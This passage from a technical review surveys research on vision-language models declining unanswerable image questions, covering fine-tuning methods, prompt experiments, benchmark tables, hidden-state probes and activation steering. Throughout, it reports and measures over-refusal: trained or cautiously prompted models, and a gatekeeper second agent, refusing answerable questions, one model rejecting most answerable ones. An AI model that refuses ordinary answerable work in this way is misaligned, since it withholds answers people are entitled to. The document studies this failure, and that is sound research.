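Wang and colleagues take a broader view of when a model should refuse. Their framework, InBoL, trains the model to refuse when the answer isn't in the image, and also when the answer is there but the model can't work it out. For example, a photograph may show a bird clearly enough for a birdwatcher to name it, but the model should still refuse if it doesn't recognise the species.

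To find such questions, the researchers had the original model answer each training question several times and took the share of correct answers as its confidence. The model should answer when its confidence is 0.8 or more and refuse when it is 0.2 or less. They also added unanswerable questions and set the confidence for these at zero. Some were made by pairing questions with the wrong image, and others were written by GPT-4o.

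SFT on this data left out the questions between the two thresholds. A modified form of DPO kept those questions and used two preferences for each, one for the correct answer over a wrong answer and one for a refusal over a wrong answer. The model's confidence sets the weights, so if it gets a question right 60% of the time, the first preference counts for 0.6 and the second for 0.4.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. "Ordinary SFT" is a comparison version that learned to refuse only when the image lacked the answer. The unanswerable questions come from BeyondVisQA, a separate benchmark, and the answerable ones come from A-OKVQA and MMMU.

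| Training | Unanswerable: refused | A-OKVQA: refused | A-OKVQA: correct | MMMU: refused | MMMU: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 1.7% | 34.2% |
| InBoL, SFT | 75.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 15.2% |
| InBoL, modified DPO | 67.8% | 17.6% | 72.2% | 56.7% | 19.7% |

Ordinary SFT more than doubled refusals of unanswerable questions and caused very few false refusals. InBoL's version of SFT raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions by another 19 points, but it also made the model refuse over a third of the A-OKVQA questions. Accuracy on A-OKVQA fell by 23 points, so the original model had probably answered most of the refused questions correctly. With the modified DPO, the model refused 17.6% of the A-OKVQA questions and lost only about 6 points of accuracy.

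Most of these false refusals seem to come from teaching the model to refuse what it doesn't know, rather than from teaching it to notice what the image lacks. Wang and colleagues wouldn't call them all false. Their score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so refusing pays whenever the model has less than an even chance of being right. More generally, if a wrong answer costs k points, refusing pays when

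chance of being right < k / (1 + k)

When someone uses a phone to read a medicine label, k might be 9, so the model should refuse unless it is at least 90% sure. A wrong guess does almost no harm if the person is identifying garden birds.

On InBoL's own score, SFT lowered the model's A-OKVQA result from 57.1 to 47.2, while the modified DPO raised it to 62.1. SFT raised the MMMU result from −30.6 to 0.1, but a model that refused every question would score 0.

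The gains on unanswerable questions did extend to real photographs. On VizWiz questions that people had marked unanswerable, the refusal rate rose from 9% to 76% with InBoL's SFT and to 70% with the modified DPO.

### Adding a signal instead of retraining the model

*CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) tried to avoid false refusals by leaving the vision-language model's original weights unchanged. It used Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors that are similar when the image and text match.

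For a multiple-choice question, the method joins the question to each option ("What color is the dress? Blue") and multiplies the resulting text vector, number by number, with the image vector. The product should contain high values if the option fits the image, so if none of the products do, the question probably has no correct option. A small trained layer converts the products into one extra vector, which the language model receives along with its usual inputs. For open-ended questions, the method compares the image with the question alone.

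Training this layer took only about 700 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions for each format. A fuller version also feeds the products into LoRA layers, which are small sets of added weights. The table compares the fuller version with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, and RGQA, an open-ended one. On MM-UPD, an answer counts as correct only if the model gets the question right in every rotated order of the options.

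| Model and benchmark | Answerable correct: original | LoRA | CLIP-UP | Unanswerable refused: original | LoRA | CLIP-UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-UPD | 67.7% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 0.1% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, MM-UPD | 78.6% | 60.0% | 70.2% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, MM-UPD | 89.0% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Ovis2-16B, MM-UPD | 88.4% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 10.0% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
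| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RGQA | 68.4% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 11.1% | 63.1% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, RGQA | 69.8% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 61.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, RGQA | 69.8% | 67.1% | 66.1% | 14.8% | 61.7% | 67.0% |
| Ovis2-16B, RGQA | 69.6% | 64.6% | 62.6% | 12.2% | 68.2% | 74.1% |

CLIP-UP usually refused more unanswerable questions than LoRA fine-tuning did, but it also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1 to 11 points. The version without LoRA layers did worse on open-ended questions, where LLaVA's accuracy dropped from 68.4% to 39.7%. Vardi and colleagues suggest that some of the lost answers didn't reflect knowledge, because a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others. That may be true of the multiple-choice questions, but RGQA's questions are open-ended and have no options to rule out.

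The near-zero starting rates on MM-UPD also make the gain look larger than it is. The prompt required the original models to reply with the letter of the correct option, which left them no way to decline. With a prompt that allowed refusal, InternVL3-8B rejected 80.2% of the unsolvable questions without any further training.

As a control, Vardi and colleagues replaced the CLIP signal with the same vector for every question. Although this vector carried no information about the image or the question, LLaVA's refusals of unsolvable questions rose from 0.1% to 75.2%, and it still answered 56.8% of the ordinary questions correctly. If it had refused three-quarters of all questions indiscriminately, it could have answered at most a quarter of the ordinary ones correctly.

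LLaVA must therefore have already been able to tell many answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the fixed vector mainly got it to act on the difference. Part of that ability may have come from traces that removed options leave in the text. The real CLIP signal improved results modestly further, raising refusals to 80.3% and accuracy on ordinary questions to 59.7%.

### Questions that are only partly answerable

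Refusing a whole question can be a mistake. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example "In front of the four elephants, what large object lies on the ground?" If the picture doesn't show four elephants, a good response corrects the number and still names the object.

The KoNA benchmark has 3,100 images. Each comes with three questions: a simple question that calls for a refusal or correction, a compound question that adds an answerable part, and a version of the compound question that is fully answerable. A response to a compound question passes only if it handles the faulty part properly and answers the rest accurately.

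Compound questions were harder for nearly every model. GPT-5 corrected 63% of simple false premises but passed only 14% of the compound questions built on them.

Kim and colleagues then trained two small models on just 1,300 examples, with 1,200 for SFT and 100 for GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several responses and learns from how their rewards compare. A response earned 1 point if it handled the faulty part properly, 0.7 if it did so but got the answerable part wrong, and 0 if it mishandled the faulty part. The table shows the share of compound questions each model passed in the three categories where the image contradicts the question or lacks the evidence to answer it.

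| Problem in the compound question | InternVL3-2B, before | InternVL3-2B, after | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 10% | 82% | 9% | 72% |
| Detail hidden or unclear in the image | 22% | 88% | 27% | 87% |
| Relationship, role or intent that no image could confirm | 12% | 93% | 16% | 89% |

Refusing more often could not by itself have produced these results, because each pass also requires an accurate answer to the other part. They are better evidence of selective refusal than a description request or an MMMU score.

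The scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the training and the test questions, so the trained models could have learned the typical phrasing of a faulty part. GPT-5-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, although its verdicts matched human ones in 94.8% of the decisions that people checked.

Only 120 of the 1,300 training examples (9%) were fully answerable, so one likely side effect is that a model looks for something to correct in every question. Compound questions also can't reveal this habit, because they always contain something to correct. It would show on the fully answerable versions, where Kim and colleagues report that their models largely kept their performance.

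## Experiments that change only the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may add an ability the model lacked, while adding an instruction to the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If that instruction makes the model decline unanswerable questions while still answering the others, the model could already distinguish many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, despite a shortage of negative samples in its training. The shortage could still be why the model answers by default.

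A model's success at abstaining is weaker evidence of its own judgment when the prompt explains what to look for. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, has a short prompt that only warns that a question may require abstention and a longer one that lists occlusion, blur and cropping among the reasons to abstain.

### Four policies on the same questions

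Suresh and colleagues gave three open models the same 900 unanswerable MoHoBench questions, either with no added instruction or with one of three instructions about refusing. The evidence-aware instruction asked the model to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction asked it to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without giving a criterion. The safety instruction asked it to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally. Because all the questions were benign, the safety instruction serves as a control for the effect of adding any text about refusing.

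The table shows how often each model refused, with the instruction placed before or after the question.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence-aware, before | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence-aware, after | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| General, before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General, after | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |
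| Safety, before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety, after | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |

The evidence-aware and general instructions raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points, while the safety instruction changed them by −2 to +13. So the models mostly responded to the meaning of the instruction. The smallest model is a partial exception, since it refused about twice as often under the safety instruction, which should have made no difference.

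An AI judge labelled each response as an attempted answer, an evidence-based refusal, a safety refusal or a generic refusal. Evidence-based refusals include responses that say the image shows too little, correct a false premise or point out an ambiguous reference. Generic refusals give no clear reason. Even under the safety instruction, at most 2.4% of responses were safety refusals.

The labels are most informative for the general instruction, because a model whose prompt contains the word "evidence" can repeat it as a reason without having checked anything. The general instruction contains no reason that the model could copy, so InternVL3-2B must have supplied its own when that instruction raised its evidence-based refusals from 8.6% to 37.3%. The evidence-aware instruction in the same position raised them less, to 31.7%.

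Moving the instruction from before the question to after it also changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the items, and changed the label on 21% to 32%. The two InternVL models refused more often when the evidence-aware instruction came first, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused more often when it came last, so no single position is best for all models.

The overall refusal rate can hide much of this switching. With the safety instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of its responses changed from answers to refusals and 7.9% changed from refusals to answers. The image and question were identical, so on many items something other than the visual evidence determined whether the model answered.

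With the evidence-aware instruction after the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 407 more questions, about 189 of which were subjective or philosophical. Its refusal rate on those questions rose from 6.2% to 68.2%, compared with a rise from 71.3% to 95.2% on false premises and from 57.2% to 91.0% on questions that depend on outside context. The additional refusals on subjective and philosophical questions are weak evidence that the model can detect a missing fact.

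Still, the evidence-aware instruction raised InternVL3-8B's refusals far more than DPO or SimPO did, though less than SFT or ORPO. The instruction experiment had no answerable questions, so it can't show how many false refusals the instruction would cause.

### Two abstention clauses in MM-AQA

MM-AQA, the benchmark that Madhusudhan and colleagues published in April 2026, includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. It has 2,079 samples, 553 from MMMU and 1,526 from the document benchmark MMLongBench-Doc, and about 45% of them are unanswerable. The researchers made questions unanswerable by masking, blurring or cropping images, hiding pages, altering numbers or rewriting the question.

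Each model received the questions with two different prompt clauses. The standard clause doesn't mention abstaining. The strong clause contains a warning that the person asking will go to prison if the model makes mistakes, and an instruction to reply "I Don't Know" if unsure. A third setup kept the standard clause but added a second agent, the same model with a different prompt, to approve each answer or replace it with an abstention. The table gives results on the MMMU part. The false refusal rates are approximate and derived from the study's other figures.

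| Model and setup | Correct abstentions | False refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard clause | 1.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong clause | 41.7% | 5% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second agent | 82.9% | 50% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5, standard clause | 4.9% | 1% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, strong clause | 37.2% | 11% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5, second agent | 61.7% | 22% | 53.6% |
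| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, standard clause | 4.0% | 1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strong clause | 18.2% | 2% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, second agent | 56.2% | 29% | 36.0% |

With the strong clause, Claude declined 41.7% of the unanswerable questions and about 5% of the answerable ones. If the clause had just made Claude more reluctant to answer any question, it would have declined both at similar rates. The effect was larger on documents, where correct abstentions rose from 17.0% to 71.2% for Claude, from 2.0% to 53.5% for GPT-5 and from 3.6% to 37.9% for Qwen. None of the three models lost more than 3 points of accuracy on documents.

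The strong clause combines permission to decline, a phrase to use and a threat. The threat is probably unnecessary. A calmer prompt, which asked Claude to consider what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding, beat the strong clause on both measures on the MMMU part, with 62.8% correct abstentions and 64.3% accuracy. The same prompt reduced accuracy much more on documents, to 46.4% from 67.3% under the standard clause, although correct abstentions reached 82.8%.

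More reasoning alone made no difference. When the standard prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 1.6% of the unanswerable MMMU questions.

Asking for a confidence score revealed more. The models rated their answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. Under the standard clause, this raised GPT-5's correct abstentions from 4.9% to 39.0% on the MMMU part and from 2.0% to 58.6% on documents, so GPT-5 was evidently unsure of many answers it gave. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same test data, which means these figures are slightly inflated.

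### What the strong clause did not fix

Even with the strong clause and step-by-step reasoning, Claude's abstention rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the question unanswerable. On the MMMU part, it abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for something impossible, 43.3% of questions with blurred, darkened or obstructed images, and 26.2% of questions with large parts of the image masked or cropped. On documents, it abstained 86.4% of the time when the researchers had removed the evidence and 37.6% when they had added a note contradicting it.

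All of these questions came with the same permission to decline, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't easily explain the differences between them. Poor perception might be part of the explanation, but not all of it. Before an altered question entered the benchmark, two VLMs from the same family as the tested models had to agree that it was unanswerable, and people reviewed any disagreement. Similar models could apparently recognise many of the masked images as inadequate when asked directly, but still answered questions about them.

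The contradictory notes are more debatable. The document still contains the correct original evidence, so it may be reasonable that a model relies on a chart over a stray caption.

### The cost of a second agent

The second agent greatly increased abstention, but Claude then refused about half of the answerable MMMU questions. This is partly because the prompt describes the agent as a gatekeeper and includes the line "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". In the single-review version, the agent must also abstain if it thinks the first agent's answer is wrong, even when the question is answerable. Many of the false refusals may therefore be judgments about the first agent's answer.

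With up to three rounds of feedback, GPT-5's accuracy on the MMMU part recovered from 53.6% to 59.1%, but its correct abstentions fell from 61.7% to 45.8%. Claude barely changed, with 39.3% accuracy and 77.8% correct abstentions.

### Whether abstention requires training

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that effective abstention "requires abstention-aware training rather than better prompting or more agents". They didn't fine-tune any model, so their experiments can't show that training would do better. Some of their results suggest that better prompting can work, since a change of wording raised Claude's abstention from 1.2% to 62.8% on the MMMU part without lowering its accuracy.

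One of the paper's arguments is that no system exceeded 65% on both accuracy and correct abstention. Claude came close on documents, with 64.6% accuracy and 71.2% correct abstention. Its accuracy on documents was only 67.3% under the standard clause, so the limit depends more on how many answerable questions it gets right than on how often it abstains.

The masked images are stronger evidence that training might help, because Claude still answered most of the questions about them when the prompt strongly discouraged answering. But a fair test would compare an instruction, fine-tuning and both together on the same answerable and unanswerable questions. The closest test is the MM-UPD experiment, in which fine-tuning beat an instruction by only 2 to 9 points for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model.

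### A warning that the question may be unanswerable

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* tested 12 models on VRD-UQA, with and without a statement in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable, and with and without a text transcript of the page. The statement significantly improved detection of unanswerable questions, the transcript generally helped, and the two together worked best overall.

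The transcript makes the words on the page easier to read without giving the model any new permission to refuse, so its benefit suggests that some failures come from perception. The models were less accurate when shown more pages at once, which fits the same explanation, although more pages also offer more plausible wrong answers.

The benefit of the statement is harder to interpret. VRD-UQA scores only unanswerable questions, so a model that became more likely to say "No answer" to every question would appear to improve. A clearer warning could also raise the score by steering models towards that phrase, the only reply counted as correct.

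### Correct answers lost to caution

An instruction to be careful can also suppress correct answers. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three open models 2,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, first with a plain prompt and then with one they call safety-constrained, which adds an instruction to abstain if the image lacks enough information for a confident answer. The added instruction is similar to the evidence-aware one in the MoHoBench experiment and, despite the prompt's name, doesn't concern harmful requests.

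| Model | VQAv2, plain → cautious | GQA, plain → cautious | POPE, plain → cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

These are abstention rates on benchmarks whose questions normally have answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Phi-3-Vision, the cautious prompt caused far more false refusals than the strong clause did in MM-AQA. Gemini 3.1 Pro did even worse in VeriOCRBench, where it rejected most valid tasks.

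Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models could still identify the answers but did not give them. To test this, they took the average difference between the models' hidden states when abstaining and when answering, and subtracted it from the hidden states while the models replied to the cautious prompt. On VQAv2, Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions fell from 32% to 9% and its correct answers rose from 63% to 81%. Most of the added answers were correct, so the prompt had suppressed correct answers.

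The results on POPE are much less convincing. Abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by only 27 points, about half the drop in abstentions. POPE consists of yes/no questions, so guessing would have done as well. The intervention may have disrupted the model's judgment, or the model may have had less suppressed knowledge than assumed in the argument.

Some of the abstentions also look reasonable. When asked where some animals lived, Qwen3-VL-8B replied "In the zoo" to the plain prompt and "Not visible" to the cautious one. If the photograph doesn't show a zoo, the second reply is better.

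### Formats that leave no room to decline

A short-answer format can make a model seem unable to abstain when it is only following the prompt. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, for example, the untrained InternVL3-8B never rejected unsolvable questions when it had to reply with a letter, but rejected most of them when the prompt allowed refusal.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* shows that giving a model an option for rejecting the question is not always enough. For questions with the correct option missing, the researchers added "None of the above" to the list and told the model to answer directly with a letter. The share of question pairs in which the larger LLaVA-NeXT model answered both questions correctly fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. When they instead explained in a sentence when to choose "None of the above", the share rose slightly, to 55.2%. The instruction to answer with a letter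 probably caused the drop, since the researchers had already found that it badly hurt detection of unsolvable questions.

Other models reacted differently. CogVLM-17B, from the same period, rose from 0.5% to 39.3% with the added option but only to 3.8% with the sentence. Because the results varied so much by model and prompt, testing one prompt on one model could not show whether prompting works in general.

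*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested safety refusals by asking models for the coordinates of things in an image, a format with no obvious way to refuse. On one benchmark, a general instruction to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 74.1% to 88.8%. Also allowing it to return dummy coordinates as a refusal did not raise the rate further (88.3%). The same change made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 43.7% of harmless ordinary questions, up from none. Giving a model a way to refuse therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse appropriately, though refusals for lack of evidence may respond differently.

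### Scoring by matching phrases

Many studies detect abstention by searching each response for set phrases. Gupta and Chakraborty's list includes "cannot tell", "unclear", "sorry" and "not visible". A search for "cannot tell" misses "I can't tell", and nothing on the list would catch "This report has no economist's commentary". Going by the list, the search would also count "I cannot provide details about that" as an answer, although they print it as an example of a refusal.

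The list can just as easily count an answer as an abstention. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Not visible" when asked whether an image contained a car, which the list counts as an abstention. But "not visible" can also mean "No", which was the model's reply to the plain prompt. This error probably inflates the 56% abstention rate on POPE, which asks about many absent objects.

Format and scoring errors can add up. Suppose a model would decline 40 of 100 unanswerable questions if it could reply freely. Requiring a letter as the answer turns 25 of those refusals into guesses, and the list of refusal phrases misses 5 of the remaining 15, so the measured abstention rate is 10%. A new prompt that allows refusal and supplies the expected phrase could raise the rate to 40% without changing the model's judgment. JDocQA's fixed sentence creates a similar problem when only some of the models have learned it.

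This error could affect MM-AQA because its strong clause supplies the phrase "I Don't Know" and its standard clause supplies no phrase. The effect is probably small, since MM-AQA searches for a wide range of phrases. The confidence scores, which don't depend on wording, also support the main result, because GPT-5 gave low scores to many of the unanswerable questions that it went on to answer.

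## What models' internal states show about unanswerable questions

A model that invents a label for a blurred bar may have missed the blur, or detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same either way, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes before it replies.

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, for every token in the input. If a probe (a small classifier like those in the shortcut audit) can predict from these numbers whether a new question is answerable, the hidden states contain information about answerability, even when the model's replies don't show it.

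### Direct answers and explicit judgments on VAD-R

*From Knowing to Abstaining*, from September 2026, compares what models reply with what their hidden states contain. Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model, wrote the questions for the paper's benchmark, VAD-R. After a filter removed questions with revealing wording, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the remaining unanswerable ones against their photographs. In 52% of the unanswerable questions that passed, the relevant detail is too small or too low in resolution, and in 44% something hides it (a question can have several problems). A human expert checked 100 test questions and confirmed 93 of the labels.

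Half of the 300 test questions are unanswerable. The direct prompt contains only the question. The explicit prompt requires a yes-or-no reply about whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined when answering directly | Unanswerable, recognised when asked | Answerable, wrongly rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
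| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

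The jump between the first two columns is partly due to models rejecting questions more readily. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised nearly every unanswerable question but also rejected most of the answerable ones. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the closed models' average rates would produce about 47 correct rejections and 300 false ones.

That doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.4-mini or Qwen3.8-27B, which identified most of the unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected fewer than 10% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B is an even clearer case. During the construction of VAD-R, it was given a suggested explanation with each of these questions and confirmed that all of them were unanswerable, but it answered 77% of them when asked directly.

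### A signal during direct answering

The researchers then examined the hidden states of two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. For each of 1,226 training questions, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would begin its reply. They averaged the states for the answerable questions and for the unanswerable ones, and drew a line from one average to the other. A new question's score is its position along that line:

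score = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the new question's hidden state, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and σ sets the scale. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

The study measures how well the scores separate the two groups using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

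On 326 new questions, the hidden states from direct answering had an AUROC of 0.90 for the 3B model and 0.94 for the 7B model. The direction d came from the explicit prompt, so the two prompts seem to produce much the same signal. The 3B model answered nearly every question, even though its hidden state just before answering already separated most answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The signal probably depends on both the image and the question, because neither alone predicted the label on VAD-R in the study's shortcut audit.

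### What the probe may be detecting

A probe can use any difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Most of VAD-R's unanswerable questions are about tiny or partly hidden things, so the probe may be detecting that something is hard to see, or that the model is unsure. Neither means that the image lacks the evidence, since some details are hard to make out but still legible.

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect unanswerable questions from the scores a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. The first token is often an uninformative word such as "the", but the full set of scores (32,000 in LLaVA) contains much more information. On VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by visually impaired people, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.9 for LLaVA and InstructBLIP with each of three prompts. Probes on later tokens did worse.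 Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a model becomes more confident in its answer as it continues from what it has already written.

Fine-tuning LLaVA on the same training data improved its performance, but it still did worse than the probe. Reading out the information was therefore easier than training the model to act on it.

However, a probe on CLIP, which matches images with text and can't answer questions, also did very well. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the datasets. In VizWiz, for example, a probe may be able to predict that a question is unanswerable just from the blur in the photograph. The LLaVA result is therefore weak evidence that the model had compared the question with the image and found something missing.

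The signal found on VAD-R transfers poorly to other benchmarks. In the VAD-R paper, the first-token probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an AUROC of 0.91 on VAD-R but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA. If the model had one general signal that an image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, the probe should have transferred much better. The hidden states may still contain other signals for covered table cells or altered photographs, which a probe trained on VAD-R wouldn't have learned to detect.

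*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested another possible signal in InstructBLIP, the model's sensitivity to the removal of visual evidence. InstructBLIP did depend on the image, but its sensitivity was close to useless for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A model's dependence on an image therefore may not indicate whether the image contains enough information to answer the question.

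### Why the signal may not reach the reply

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore something that a classifier can read easily.

VAD-R tried to strengthen the link by fine-tuning the 3B model so that its score during direct answering moved closer to its score under the explicit prompt. The share of questions on which the model correctly chose to answer or abstain rose from 76.67% to 77.33%, a gain of two questions out of 300. The gain may have been small because the explicit prompt changes much more than this score. In the last layer, switching prompts moved the average hidden state about nine times as far in other directions as along the answerability direction.

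They attribute the gap to training that rewards answering but didn't test this hypothesis. The direct prompt never mentions declining, so some of the gap could equally come from how the models interpret the request. A proper test would be to fine-tune a copy of a model only on answers, as Ahmed and colleagues did, and check whether the probe still worked as abstention fell.

### Training the model to decide first

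Rep2Act, the fine-tuning method introduced with VAD-R, trains the model to begin its output with a single letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then give an explanation and the reply.

The first of two training stages keeps the model frozen and trains a small classifier to predict the letter from the hidden states of the later layers, where the two groups are easiest to separate. The second stage trains the classifier together with added LoRA weights, so that the model imitates the example responses and meets two further conditions.

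The first is a margin between the letters. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score, and the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (score of the correct letter − score of the wrong letter))

If U is correct and scores 2.4 while A scores 2.0, the model picks the right letter but still receives a penalty of 0.6. The penalty disappears only when the correct letter leads by at least 1, which discourages narrow leads.

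The other condition keeps the rest of the response consistent with the letter, since the model might otherwise write U and then name a number. Training compares the probability the model assigns to the correct explanation and reply after the correct letter with the probability it assigns to the same text after the wrong letter. It penalizes the model unless the first probability is clearly higher.

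When the trained model gets a new question, the method combines the classifier's prediction with the model's preference between the letters. It inserts the winning letter, and the model continues generating after it.

The table compares Rep2Act with ordinary SFT for the 3B model.

| Training | Correct decisions | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 100% | 13.3% |
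| SFT, short replies | 63.00% | 98.00% | 28.00% |
| SFT, short replies after written reasoning | 77.33% | 81.33% | 73.33% |
| SFT, detailed replies | 77.67% | 92.00% | 63.33% |
| Rep2Act | 86.33% | 86.67% | 86.00% |

Much of the improvement came from better target responses. A model trained to reply "I cannot answer" declined 28% of unanswerable questions, while one trained to name the missing evidence declined 63%. Rep2Act added almost 9 points of accuracy to the best version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it refused more answerable questions than the version trained on detailed replies did.

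The extra gain seems to come mostly from training the decision, not from reading the hidden states. With the classifier but neither of the two added penalties, accuracy was 73.00%. Either penalty alone raised it to about 78%, and both together raised it to 86.33%. In a separate comparison of the decisions alone, adding the classifier's prediction to the trained model's own choice of letter improved accuracy by 1 point for the 3B model and not at all for the 7B model.

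For the 7B model, a first-token probe on the frozen model was right on 87.33% of the questions, compared with 88.33% for Rep2Act. Rep2Act's advantage is clearer in the explanations. When the probe classified a question as unanswerable, the system inserted the start of a refusal and the model completed it with a reason. With the 3B model, only 26% of this system's responses gave a correct answer or a correct reason for declining, compared with 30% for the untrained model. When asked for the number on a distant blue billboard, the probe-based system responded that there was no billboard, while Rep2Act responded that the billboard was too far away and out of focus.

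Rep2Act's results on TUBench are mixed. With the benchmark's own prompts, the 3B model's average F1 rose from 29.6% to 53.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2% but below the 65.4% that calling every question unanswerable would score. Average accuracy rose less, from 59.2% to 64.9%. It rose from 55.3% to 71.8% on questions about tables but fell from 71.4% to 68.2% on photographs, the kind of image in VAD-R. Because accuracy fell on photographs, it is hard to attribute the overall improvement to better general judgment of visual evidence.

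### Changing the hidden state to cause refusals

Researchers can get stronger evidence about cause and effect from activation steering, in which they alter a model's hidden states and observe how it replies. Suresh and colleagues sorted unanswerable MoHoBench questions by whether the untrained model refused or answered them. They subtracted the average hidden state for the answered questions from the average for the refused ones. They then added a fixed multiple of this difference to the hidden states at one layer while the model processed new questions and wrote its replies.

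Steering raised refusals in all 21 combinations of three models and seven prompts, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Only one increase was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. With no instruction in the prompt, the increases were 8.0 points for InternVL3-2B, 4.4 for InternVL3-8B and 5.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, far smaller than those from SFT.

Any disturbance might make a model refuse more often, so Suresh and colleagues also tested a random direction of the same size and a direction derived from the same examples with the "refused" and "answered" labels shuffled within each category. Neither control reliably raised refusals, and the real direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusals than either. The researchers tested only one direction of each kind per model, with two of the seven prompts.

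The experiment shows that this direction can cause refusals, but not that it represents missing evidence. Every question used to find it was unanswerable, and the direction separates those the model refused from those it answered, so it could reflect general caution. Suresh and colleagues likewise warn that their result doesn't show that an unaltered model judges answerability this way.

Some results suggest that the direction represents more than caution. With no instruction in the prompt, steering raised refusals of subjective and philosophical questions by only 1.6 to 2.6 points. The models also refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point. Like the checks after fine-tuning, though, these are limited because they don't use answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones.

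### Steering with sparse features

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific parts of the hidden state to change. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable.

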